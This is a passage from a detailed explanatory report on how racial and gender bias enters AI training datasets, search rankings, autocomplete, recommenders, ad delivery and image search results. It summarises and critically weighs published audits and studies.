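| Latino | Bull and horse riding, luxury cars, soccer | Off-road motorcycling, nutrition, women's rights |
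| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, the military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
| South Asian | Kabaddi (a contact sport), cricket, Indian religions | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | Culture, fruit and vegetables, markets |
| White | Men's health, ice hockey, ageing | Beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

Black men's themes are mostly sports, much like the output of the hypothetical athlete generator described earlier. White people's themes include ordinary parts of life, such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which the researchers take as a sign that the collection treats white people as the default. White people's PMI scores are also low, partly because of the ceiling on large groups' scores described earlier. The top topic for white men scores 0.62, while Islam scores 2.30 for Middle Eastern women.

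The list needs careful interpretation. "Java (programming language)" ranked high for Southeast Asian people because Java is also an Indonesian island, and the researchers could not explain why "volcanic eruption" ranked high for Black women. Some regional themes also result from the method, because the classifier learned the groups from pictures whose captions named countries. This explains cricket and Bollywood better than it explains poverty and hunger.

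### From the data to the models

A skew in the data affects users only if models learn it, which the researchers tested for gender. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "client", they calculated the share of women among pictures that showed only men or only women. They measured how much closer CLIP places each word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. They also used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures for each category and counted the women.

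The researchers report the fit as R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relationship with another set explains. It ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For one CLIP model it was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on the test pictures used. For two versions of Stable Diffusion it was 0.64 and 0.63. The 60–70% figure given earlier comes from these results. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three percentage points. The researchers suspect that much of the remaining variation comes from indirect links, in which a word becomes associated with a gender through other words that often appear with it.

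The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the social categories with people who weren't white. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* therefore shows that the data link Middle Eastern and Black people with crime words, but not that this link causes any model to do the same. Even for gender, the data predicted the model's associations much less well within small sets of related words. Almost all the crime words leaned male in both the data and CLIP, but the words that leaned most strongly in the data were not reliably the ones that did so in CLIP. The researchers recommend retraining a model on data with a different racial balance, which would be a firmer test.

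### African American Language in text corpora

Language models learn from text collections, or corpora, whose authors rarely mention their race, so researchers can look at dialect instead. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, spoken by many but not all African Americans and by some other people. In AAL, "he be driving" means he drives regularly, and speakers can leave out "is", as in "he at home". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for AAL and contrasted it with White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia.

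A document counted as African American Language (AAL) if a classifier that earlier researchers had built from Twitter posts rated AAL its most likely variety. The table lists four of the corpora, with C4 in two versions.

| Corpus | Documents | Share labelled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (estimate from a sample) | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| C4 before its block list | 395 million | 0.11% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
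| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

Deas and colleagues compare AAL's share of documents with the Black share of the US population, about 13%. That benchmark is too high, because many Black Americans don't speak AAL or don't write in it. But the shortfall is so large that AAL would still be underrepresented against a lower one.

The true shares may be even smaller. Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics judged 1,054 texts from the two versions of C4. They found features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a 50–60% probability of being AAL, and in 23.0% of those to which it gave a probability of at least 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, that merely resembled AAL. But the classifier could also miss a few lines of AAL in a document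 written mostly in another variety.

Much of the AAL in C4 also misrepresents the people who speak it. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-written, and others came from forum users or companies borrowing the style, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". The annotators rated 28.9% of the AAL texts as inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes.

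Those last two figures are weak evidence. Annotator agreement (kappa) was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes, the latter no better than chance. "Inappropriate" is also a broad label. Many of the texts contained swear words disguised with asterisks or odd spellings, which a reader might not want from a chatbot but which don't necessarily demean anyone.

About 12% of the African American Language (AAL) documents in C4, and nearly 15% in the version without the block list, share a run of at least eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds because no collection of lyrics is complete. They value hip hop as part of Black culture, but point out that lyrics aren't everyday speech and that pretraining provides no labels to distinguish the two.

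### What the filters remove

C4's developers removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues found that this block list removed a disproportionate amount of AAL. *Data Caricatures* reports that it cut the number of AAL documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while C4 as a whole lost under 8%. The list did some of what its makers intended, as annotators found more inappropriate and stereotyped texts in the version without it. It also changed the mix of AAL features that remained, making omission of "is", previously the most frequent, much less prominent.

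Newer corpora rely on filters that score each document. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of these filters on equal numbers of African American Language and White Mainstream English texts from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave the White Mainstream English texts a higher average score, so they are more likely to keep those texts. These included filters that check a document's language and filters that screen for toxic content. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as a model of good writing.

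How many documents a filter would remove depends on where a developer sets the cut-off, so an average score doesn't show this. The White Mainstream English texts were also about 50% longer than the AAL texts, which may affect some scores. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of spoken AAL over tweets and lyrics, and 12 favoured tweets over lyrics. But few such transcripts exist online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the representation of AAL more than the choice of filter.

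### The dispute over scale

Random caption errors tend to cancel out in a larger dataset because they point in different directions, but a tendency shared across the sources remains. If a group makes up 10% of all pictures and 15% of those with crime captions, collecting five times as many pictures from the same sources will still leave it at 15% of those with crime captions. Some developers have nonetheless argued that a large enough collection makes careful selection unnecessary, because right captions will outweigh wrong ones. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) traces this view to work such as Google's ALIGN model, whose developers wrote that scaling up could replace heavy curation.

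Collections seldom grow uniformly. When LAION expanded its English data from 400 million pictures to about 2.3 billion, in a set called LAION-2B-en, it also lowered the minimum cosine similarity it required between a picture and its caption from 0.3 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues ran a hate-speech classifier on samples of both collections and found that the share of hateful captions rose from 0.298% to 0.344%. This is an increase of about 15%, or 12% after a cautious allowance for sampling error, but the looser filter may have caused some of it. The figures are also weak evidence about race, because the classifier's makers trained it on hate against women and immigrants, and *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* reports that many of its high scores are for sexual content.

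Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP models with the same design but different training data on 597 photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. Each model assigned every face one of eight descriptions: a human being, an animal, a gorilla, a chimpanzee, an orangutan, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person. The model trained on LAION-400M labelled 14.0% of the Black men and 21.2% of the Black women "criminal". For the model trained on the larger collection, the figures were 77.4% and 41.3%. That model also labelled fewer of all the faces "human being", 9.4% compared with 18.6%.

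That test used one large design, with 428 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) extended it to 14 models in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*. With more data, "criminal" labels rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in the large design, but fell by 20% and 47% in smaller designs with around 150 million parameters. These figures seem to be percentage points, since the earlier rise from 14.0% to 77.4% is 63 points, and a relative increase of 65% would have reached only 23%. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) nevertheless wrote in its headline announcing the study that larger datasets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals.

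The size of these effects is uncertain for other reasons too. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, wording or model designs could reverse the results, and that training settings beyond their control probably mattered. They argue that they made the most standard choices available and still found harm. The photographs may also have made the label "criminal" more likely, because they show unsmiling people in identical grey T-shirts against a white background, rather like police photographs. The large model trained on more data chose "criminal" for 61% of white faces as well. But this resemblance can't explain why groups photographed in the same way got different results. The study's most robust finding doesn't depend on scale. Every model assigned "criminal" more readily to Black and Latino faces than to white and Asian ones, whichever collection it had learned from.

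In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tried to separate the effects of model size, dataset size and data source on bias. They compared OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million unpublished image-caption pairs, with OpenCLIP, an open version trained on pairs from LAION. Increasing the LAION data from 400 million to 2 billion pairs increased OpenCLIP's bias. The data source also made a difference when model size and the amount of data were held equal, and they judged it the main influence on the pattern of bias.

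It is less certain which data source produces more racial bias, and the answer may well depend on the test. Al Sahili and colleagues report more racial skew with LAION's data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* cites the same team's audit under another title but describes OpenAI's CLIP as more racially biased. In the 2023 face test, too, OpenAI's model labeled 20.4% of Black men as criminals, compared with 14.0% for the LAION-400M model.

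In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) examined who appears in the dataset by sampling about a million links from its English part (LAION-2B-en) and its multilingual part. They could download 464,161 pictures, in which they found 79,902 usable faces. Two classifiers classified 50–60% of the faces as white, whereas equal shares for six groups would be about 16% each. The multilingual part was only slightly more diverse.

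The classifiers disagreed about smaller groups, with one labeling more people as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than the other did. On its own benchmark, the more accurate classifier identifies race correctly for 93.7% of white faces and 75.4% of others, so the figures for minorities are the least reliable. The audit also did not test the effect of scale or examine captions. Still, the share of white people it found is close to the share the other audit found among the people it could classify in LAION-400M. This suggests that a collection more than ten times as large has much the same racial balance.

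### Scarcity and skewed content compared

Enlarging a collection can provide more pictures of a scarce group without changing that balance. If 7% of the people in a collection are Black, a collection five times as large with the same makeup will include five times as many Black people, which may be enough for a model to learn how varied they are. The associations in the captions will stay the same unless the new pictures come from different places.

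A shortage of pictures alone can't explain the association with crime. East Asian people are much less common than white people in LAION-400M, yet both groups' shares fall by the same 22% in captions with crime words. In the 2024 face test, the large model trained on more data labelled 28% of Asian faces as criminals, less than half the rate for white faces. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues add that in earlier work on recognising facial expressions, unequal group sizes affected models only modestly, while skewed links between groups and expressions affected them strongly, though they caution that the effects vary from one use to another.

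When training data contain little African American Language (AAL), a few sources can dominate it and skew its content. Roughly 34,000 AAL documents in C4 overlap with hip hop lyrics. They make up less than 0.01% of C4, too little to affect what a model learns about English overall, but about 12% of the AAL. Collecting ten times as much text from the same sites would give a model ten times as much AAL, but about 12% of it would still overlap with song lyrics.

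## How ranking decides which associations people see

A search engine may find thousands of pictures that match a query, but few people look beyond the first page. The order of the results therefore determines which associations in the data people see.

Ranking systems usually follow the Probability Ranking Principle, sorting items by how likely the user is to find them relevant. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) explains that this order benefits users most on a wide range of common measures. Recommenders and social media feeds often sort instead by predicted engagement, the chance that a user will click on, watch or share an item.

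Sorting results by relevance can amplify a skew even when the relevance scores are accurate. Suppose 90% of people who search for "CEO" want a picture of a man and 10% want a picture of a woman. Every picture of a man then has a relevance of 0.9 and every picture of a woman 0.1, so all the men come first. If there are enough pictures of men to fill the first page, it will show no women. The same would happen with two racial groups.

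### From a small difference in score to a large one in attention

Exposure is the share of users' attention that an item can expect from its position in the ranking. Singh and Joachims illustrate it with a website that shows employers a ranked list of six applicants for a software job, three men and three women. A common formula sets the exposure at position r to 1/log₂(1 + r).

| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
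|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's average relevance is only 0.03 higher than the women's, but their average exposure is 0.71, compared with 0.39 for the women. The women therefore get about 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims give the loss as 30%, which doesn't match the formula they cite.)

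A relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. As Singh and Joachims point out, a gap of 0.03 could arise because 3% of employers are biased against women. If applicants were sorted by relevance, the women would then lose nearly half their exposure to all employers, including the 97% who aren't biased. The calculation would be the same for two racial groups.

The formula only approximates how people look at a page. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) confirms that items below the first few positions are generally much less visible. But *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that an item that looks unlike its neighbours draws more attention than its position predicts. One Black face on a page of white faces might therefore get more attention than the formula suggests, although that research didn't concern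 race.

### How clicks reinforce the order

Many systems use clicks as evidence of relevance, but people can only click on what they notice. Suppose two photos are equally good, and each gets a click from half the people who notice it. Out of 1,000 users, all notice the photo in first place and 630 notice the one in second place, so the first gets 500 clicks and the second 315. A system that only counts clicks will rate the first photo as much better and keep it on top, where it will continue to get more clicks.

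Engineers can correct for this by dividing each photo's clicks by the share of users who noticed it, which gives 500 for both. The correction requires a good estimate of that share, and it can't help a photo ranked so low that nobody sees it. It also doesn't remove the effect of users' own preferences. If users click more often on the one of two equally prominent photos that fits a stereotype, that photo will still have the higher corrected figure.

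Early luck can matter for the same reason. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, note that social media creators' incomes depend heavily on recommendations, and that the creators of the best content are unlikely to have the most followers in the end. In simulations, changing the order in which a recommender introduced new creators to users greatly improved the chance of a fair outcome without reducing user satisfaction.

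### Arrest ads and Black-identifying names

One of the first large studies of race and search results examined the ads beside them. A search for the name of Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, brought up an Instant Checkmate ad suggesting an arrest, although the company had no arrest record under that name. Searches for three women called Jill brought up neutral ads from the same company, even though it had arrest records under all three names.

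In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether this was a pattern, starting with 63 first names that earlier research had found were given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white ones. Sweeney collected the full names of 2,184 real people with these first names and searched for each on Google.com and on Reuters.com, where Google also supplied the ads. The table shows how many of Instant Checkmate's ads suggested an arrest.

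| Site | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | 291 of 488 ads (60%) | 308 of 638 ads (48%) |
| Google.com | 335 of 366 ads (92%) | 53 of 66 ads (80%) |

Chance is unlikely to explain either gap (p < 0.001 on Reuters.com and p < 0.01 on Google.com). Some names were exceptions. "Dustin", a mostly white name, drew arrest ads 81% of the time on Reuters.com, and "Imani", a mostly Black name, drew neutral ads 75% of the time.

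These percentages leave out searches that brought up no Instant Checkmate ad. On Google.com, the 835 Black-identifying names drew 366 of the company's ads, while the 1,349 white-identifying names drew 66. That works out at about 40 arrest ads per 100 Black-identifying names and 4 per 100 white-identifying names. The two groups weren't perfectly matched, however, because among the people Sweeney found through a people-search site, those with white-identifying names were more prominent online.

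Instant Checkmate wrote the ads, so the web pages in Google's index can't explain their wording. Sweeney leaves open who or what caused the difference. Google let an advertiser submit several texts for one search, showed them equally often at first, and then favoured whichever drew the most clicks. If people clicked more on "arrested?" beside names they took to be Black, Google would have shown that text with those names more often. But Instant Checkmate could also have supplied different texts for different names.

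The company's founders told Sweeney that they had assigned ad texts to groups of last names, not first names. If so, the difference probably arose in Google's system or from users' clicks. But the ads were matched to exact full names, and few people search for most private individuals, so the system would probably have had to pool clicks across many names to learn such a pattern. Sweeney had no access to click data that could show whether it did.

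### "Black girls"

The best-known case about the results themselves comes from Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). Around 2010 or 2011, Noble, then a doctoral student in information science, typed "black girls" into Google while looking for things that might interest a group of young girls, and got a page full of pornography. The book's publisher describes the results for "white girls" as radically different. Noble argues that search engines reinforce racism and that the public wrongly treats their results as neutral.

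Google had changed its algorithm by 2012, and pornography no longer dominated the results for "black girls". In 2018 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, tweeted that the results described in publicity for Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* couldn't be reproduced. The IEEE's historian then admitted not having read the book and apologised. Because the algorithm had changed, failing to reproduce the results in 2018 was weak evidence of what Google had shown years earlier.

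A better defence of Google is that the pornographic pages existed, their owners worked hard to rank well for such phrases, and many people who typed "black girls" may have been looking for them. Reporting bias could also have contributed, because pornographic sites commonly use race as a category, while a page about a girls' football team may not mention the players' race. But this defence does not easily explain why "white girls" gave such different results, since ordinary pages are even less likely to label girls as white.

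The change in Google's results for "black girls" is evidence that ranking contributed to the earlier page of pornography, because Google had other pages it could show. Nobody seems to have counted the matching pages in the index at the time, so how much of the skew came from the ranking is unknown. Noble's searches are individual cases, which can show that a search engine produced a degrading page but not how often.

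### Autocomplete

A search engine can also suggest an association before the user has finished typing. The cover of Noble's book shows suggestions for "why are black women so", including "angry", "loud", "lazy" and "sassy", along with "attractive" and "confident".

Autocomplete draws on popular queries and suggests them to people who may have had a different question in mind. If choosing a suggestion counts as another search for it, being suggested can help a query stay popular.

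*Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) collected autocomplete suggestions about 382 social groups, 99 of them racial, from Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, yielding about 2,000 stereotypes covering 274 groups. Google had switched off suggestions for groups that often attract hate speech, and most of the offensive suggestions came from Yahoo. The search engines have different users, but this contrast suggests that a company's filtering strongly affects which popular queries become suggestions. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024) used a similar method to test chatbots, giving seven language models unfinished questions such as "Why are [group]", modelled on a 2013 study of autocomplete.

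### Data voids

Sometimes a search engine has few good pages to rank. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) use the term "data void" for queries where the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". They show how manipulators can exploit these gaps, for example by filling them with false information. A group could also invent a phrase, publish pages that use it and encourage people to search for it, so that its pages have little competition.

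The phrase "black on white crime" may have been such a query. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers in a Charleston church in 2015, wrote that a news story had prompted him to search Google for it. According to Pacific Standard's *Dylann Roof's Fateful Google Search*, Roof wrote that the first site to come up belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Criminologists and reporters are less likely to use that phrase than people who want to present crime as a racial conflict, so a system that matches words would tend to find pages by those people.

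*Dylann Roof murdered nine people because of a lie about 'black-on-white crime'* (2018), from the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups, partly blames Google's algorithm for Roof's radicalisation. The evidence for this is weak. WGBH's *What Happened When Dylann Roof Asked Google for Information About Race* (2017) points out that nobody can know what results Roof saw. The account also comes from a murderer explaining his own crime, and many other people must have made the same search without becoming violent.

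In a data void, reordering the results may not help much, because better pages don't exist or use different words. A search engine could look for pages with the same meaning but different wording, warn users that reliable results are scarce, or wait for someone to write better pages. But Google could improve the results for "black girls" by ranking the pages it already had differently.

### How recommenders can sort people without knowing their race

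A recommender can separate racial groups without storing anyone's race. One common method recommends what similar users follow. Suppose 40% of the people who follow a creator of videos about natural Black hair also follow a certain cook, compared with 5% of all users. The system will recommend the cook to the hair creator's other followers. If most of those followers are Black, the Black share of the cook's audience will grow, whatever the cook's race or the subject of the cook's videos.

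Another method recommends similar items. A system that turns videos into embeddings may place two creators close together because they look alike, speak the same dialect or use the same music. It might then recommend Black creators mainly to people who already watch other Black creators. This could help a new creator find a loyal audience but also keep that creator from reaching anyone else. In both methods, the pattern comes from users' behaviour and content, and the recommender can strengthen it by repeatedly acting on it.

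There is very little direct evidence of how far this happens by race. The audits described in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) mostly concern politics and radicalisation. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audits have concentrated on search engines and YouTube, with few of TikTok and none of Instagram or YouTube Shorts. The 2024 survey, however, lists one that covered Shorts. An audit of TikTok that examined demographics found that age had the most influence on what people saw. The 2025 paper also found that earlier TikTok results were hard to reproduce and quickly went out of date.

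No large audit from 2024 to 2026 seems to have measured how a major social media recommender distributes exposure among creators of different races. To do this, outsiders would need to know the race of many creators and viewers, and to separate the recommender's effects from viewers' own choices. The claim that recommenders segregate audiences by race is plausible but largely untested.

### Ad delivery

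The evidence is much better for social media ads, because anyone can buy them and run a controlled test. An advertiser chooses an audience and a budget, and the platform decides which members of that audience see the ad. Facebook holds an automatic auction for each ad space and considers the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that the user will respond, and the ad's quality.

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this process skews audiences by race. Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their location. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to build audiences of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. If someone in an area used for white voters saw the ad, that person was almost certainly on the list of white voters.

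In one experiment, ads ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and differed only in content. An ad for a list of the year's best albums reached an audience that was 45% white, compared with 80% for an ad about country albums and 13% for one about hip hop. Job ads for lumberjacks reached an audience that was more than 70% white, while ads for janitors reached one that was more than 75% Black.

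The job ads always drew white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another, so some of the racial difference might have been a difference between places. The researchers removed this problem for housing ads by running each one twice, with the areas swapped the second time. The Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to over 72%, depending on the housing ad. A generic ad unrelated to housing had about the same Black share as the highest of these, so the housing ads that differed most from it were those that reached relatively few Black people.

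Ali and colleagues also tested whether people's reactions to the ads caused the skew. They made almost completely transparent pictures, which users saw as blank white squares but software could still read. Among all US users, the hidden pictures with stereotypically male subjects still reached a larger share of men than those with female subjects. The test concerned gender, but it strongly suggests that Facebook classified the pictures automatically and predicted who would respond. Visible ads were also skewed from the start, before many people could have clicked on them.

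A racial difference in who sees an ad for hip hop albums may reflect only differences in taste. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) looked for a skew that would be harder to justify. They paired for-profit colleges, where 25% of students are Black, with public colleges, where 14% are. The colleges they chose weren't very selective and offered online degrees. The ads in each pair had almost the same wording and showed only a logo or campus. In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

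For one pair of colleges, the gap was 7 percentage points with the neutral ads and 11 with the colleges' own ads, which showed students' faces. Both colleges had the same audience and the same competition from other advertisers, so the gap with neutral ads probably came from what Meta, Facebook's owner, had learned about who responds to each college. For-profit colleges have a history of recruiting heavily among racial minorities. A system that predicts a person's interest from the behaviour of similar users can continue that pattern even when a college asks for a balanced audience. The faces in the colleges' own ads gave the system more information to base its predictions on.

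*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows that audits tend to understate racial gaps in ad delivery when auditors have to guess people's race. For example, an ad might reach 60% of the Black people and 40% of the white people in an audience with equal numbers of each. If the auditor mislabels a fifth of each group, the measured rates will be 56% and 44%, so a 20-point gap will look like a 12-point gap.

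The strongest evidence that delivery matters is a change Meta made to its ad delivery system. In 2022 the US government accused Meta of using algorithms that relied partly on race and other protected characteristics to decide who saw housing ads, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* To settle the case, Meta built a system that adjusts bids until the racial and gender mix of an ad's audience is close to that of the people eligible to see it, weighted by how many ads they usually see. The settlement put Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

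In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same ads with and without Meta's system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery. Racial skew, measured by total variation distance as Meta does, was above 10% for all 18 ads without the system and below 10% for all 18 with it. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it reduced skew much less there. An ad for a hair product reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without the system, 55–60% when the researchers labelled it a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when they labelled it a housing ad.

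On average across the tests, Meta's system cut the number of people an ad reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. Running a separate campaign for each group, with the budget split equally, reached more people for the same money, so the loss came from the system's design.

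## What image search shows and what viewers take from it

Most audits of image search use job titles as queries, because government statistics on who does each job provide a benchmark. The earliest large audits counted men and women, and later ones extended the method to race.

### Occupations

For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded Google's top 100 pictures for each of 96 jobs in July 2013. Three paid workers labelled the gender of the people in each picture. The researchers dropped jobs with unclear results, such as "hairdresser", where many pictures also showed a client. For the remaining 45 jobs, they estimated that if half the people in a job were women, about 45% of the pictures would show women. They found weaker evidence (p = 0.06) that the results exaggerated existing imbalances, making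 mostly male jobs look even more male.

Some jobs were much further off. Women made up 11% of the results for "CEO" but 27% of American CEOs, as Langston (2015) reported. (A later test by the University of Washington found that "CEO" had come to match the statistics but "CEO United States" still showed fewer women.)

Kay and colleagues also described a "sexy construction worker problem", in which many pictures of women in that job were sexualised caricatures showing people who almost certainly weren't construction workers. Across all the jobs, raters thought people of the less common gender looked slightly less professional, though this could reflect the raters' own expectations as well as the pictures. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) found that women appeared lower than men in the results for many jobs, so viewers probably saw a smaller share of women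 than the full results contained.

In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) examined race as well as gender. They compared search results with the 2020 US workforce and estimated that a job with 22% people of colour, the workforce average, would have 16% in its search results. A job with 50% women would have 42%, little better than in the earlier audit. The shortfall was larger for women in percentage points (8 compared with 6), but larger for people of colour as a fraction of their share of the job (27% compared with 16%).

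The figure for people of colour combines several groups. A page could reach 22% with Asian workers alone and show no Black or Indigenous people.

### Artificial intelligence and migrants

Some subjects, such as artificial intelligence, have no workforce statistics to compare image results with. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021) studied pictures of artificial intelligence in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*. In February 2020 they had 200 automated browsers search for "artificial intelligence" on Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, the Russian engine Yandex and the Chinese engine Baidu. The browsers started with no search history, which limited personalisation, and two people coded the top 30 results.

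Most of the pictures showed a human-like figure or part of one, such as a brain. On the four Western engines, many of the figures had no identifiable race, but those that did were almost all white. Only Yandex and Baidu showed any non-white figures.

These results depend partly on counting robots made of white material as racially white, which could be disputed because manufacturers also make white refrigerators. That objection doesn't apply to the pictures of human developers and users, most of whom were white too. The sample was small, at roughly 30 to 45 different pictures per engine.

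The same researchers found the opposite skew for migrants in *Auditing the representation of migrants in image web search results* (Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa, 2022), where they used a similar set-up to search for seven words in English and German. Among pictures that included people, the average share showing people who looked non-white was 96% for "migrant", 53% for "expat" and 31% for "Einwanderer", a German word for immigrant. For the other four words it was around 80% or more.

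The browsers ran in Germany, where about 70% of foreign residents came from Europe, so Urman and colleagues concluded that results for words such as "migrant" overrepresented non-white people. Results for "refugee" roughly matched the country's refugees, most of whom had come from Asia and Africa.

Whether a larger share of the results helps a group depends on the query. More Black faces would weaken a stereotype in results for "lawyer" but strengthen one in results for "thief". Of the seven result pages, the one for "migrant" has the largest share of non-white people, but it links them with being foreign. "Expat", which can also mean someone living outside their own country, brings up many more white people.

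On the Western engines, large crowds dominated the results for most of the words for migrants, even though every query was singular. Urman and colleagues cite experiments in which people viewed immigrants less favourably as groups than as individuals. Their study also found few pictures of people at work. The share was 22–35% for "expat" and the German words for refugee and guest worker, and about 10% or less for most of the other words.

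The comparison with Germany's population is rough. It uses region of origin as a proxy for race, and someone who types the English word "migrant" may not be thinking of Germany. The coders also labelled whole pictures, while population statistics count people. Children appeared in 77% of the pictures for "refugee", while 27.4% of refugees in Germany were under 15. A photo of one child with four adults counts as a picture with a child, so these figures aren't directly comparable. The figures for race may have the same problem.

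### What people actually search for

All these researchers chose their own queries. *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) instead used real queries from 643 US residents who had installed a browser extension that recorded their searches between August and December 2020. In August 2022 the team ran 54,070 different queries on Google and Bing and saved the results.

They were interested in open-ended queries about people, ones that bring up people without determining who they are. This excludes "Taylor Swift" and "fall outfits women". The table shows how they narrowed the queries.

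| Step | Queries left |
|---|---|
| All queries | 54,070 |
| At least a quarter of the pictures show people | 21,539 |
| No named person, place or other entity | 4,387 |
| No sexual results | 3,728 |
| Manual check | 1,481 |

Fashion was the largest category, with over 30% of the 1,481 queries. Art, children and sports each had between 5% and 10%. The queries date from 2020 and include "tuxedo", "tattoo", "stretching" and "covid patients".

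Gleason and colleagues then took 220 queries from the 15 largest categories and paid 683 people to label faces in the top 15 results. The most common skin tone on both search engines was 2, the second lightest on the ten-point Monk scale. About two thirds of the pictures showed tones from 1 to 3. The average was 3.19 on Google and 2.99 on Bing, and every category was significantly lighter than the scale's midpoint of 5.5.

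These results clearly lean towards light skin relative to the middle of the scale. Gleason and colleagues used that midpoint because they had no figures for how skin tones are distributed in the population. In a country where most people are white, an accurate set of pictures could also average well below 5.5. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the people in the results are lighter-skinned than the US population, or by how much.

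The labels were less reliable for skin tone (kappa between 0.44 and 0.52) than for gender (0.81 to 0.85). Labellers' own skin tone was also related to the tones they chose, and most labellers had light skin. Reweighting the labels so that every skin tone was equally represented among labellers raised the averages to 3.55 and 3.41, which are still light.

An audit of stock photos shows how counts of race and skin tone can differ. Chichester (2022) searched five photo libraries for health topics and coded 495 pictures. About half included someone who appeared to belong to a racial or ethnic minority, according to Medical Xpress (2023), but the pictures for healthy eating and quitting smoking included nobody with dark skin. The same shortage of dark-skinned people can appear in search results when websites use photos from these libraries.

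Gleason and colleagues' findings suggest that audits of occupations cover only a small part of what people search for. The study doesn't show exactly how rare job searches are, because its categories came from a general list of subjects and a query like "doctor" would probably have counted as medicine. Still, an audit of 45 jobs can't show how often users see a skewed page, and it would miss fashion searches.

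Open-ended queries about people also made up only about 3% of distinct queries, though a search engine with billions of users would still handle a great many of them. Queries about jobs may deserve extra attention anyway, because pictures of a profession can affect who thinks of joining it.

Black participants used the word "Black" in about 10% of their searches for people, compared with about 1% for other participants. Someone might search for "fall outfits", see mostly white models, and try again with "fall outfits for black women". Gleason and colleagues suggest that some users may need such words to find results that represent them. Only 49 of the participants were Black, so the 10% figure is uncertain.

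The researchers also removed sexual results to protect the people labelling them, so they couldn't test for pages like the one Noble found for "black girls". The audit's results date from 2022, the year Google released the Monk scale and announced plans to use it in ranking, so Google and Bing may show different people now.

### What people believe after seeing the results

Viewers tend to prefer pages that fit a stereotype. Kay and colleagues rearranged real search results to vary the numbers of men and women, then asked people to choose a picture for a business presentation and rate the page. Participants more often chose pictures of the gender more common in the job, and they gave higher ratings to pages that showed mostly that gender. A search engine that learns from clicks could therefore learn to favour pictures that fit the stereotype.

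In another experiment, Kay and colleagues tested whether the pages changed beliefs. They asked American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to estimate the percentage of women in various jobs. Two weeks later, they showed the same people one of the rearranged pages for each job and asked for a new estimate. On average, the page determined about 7% of the new estimate, so replacing an all-male page with an all-female one would raise someone's estimate by about 7 percentage points.

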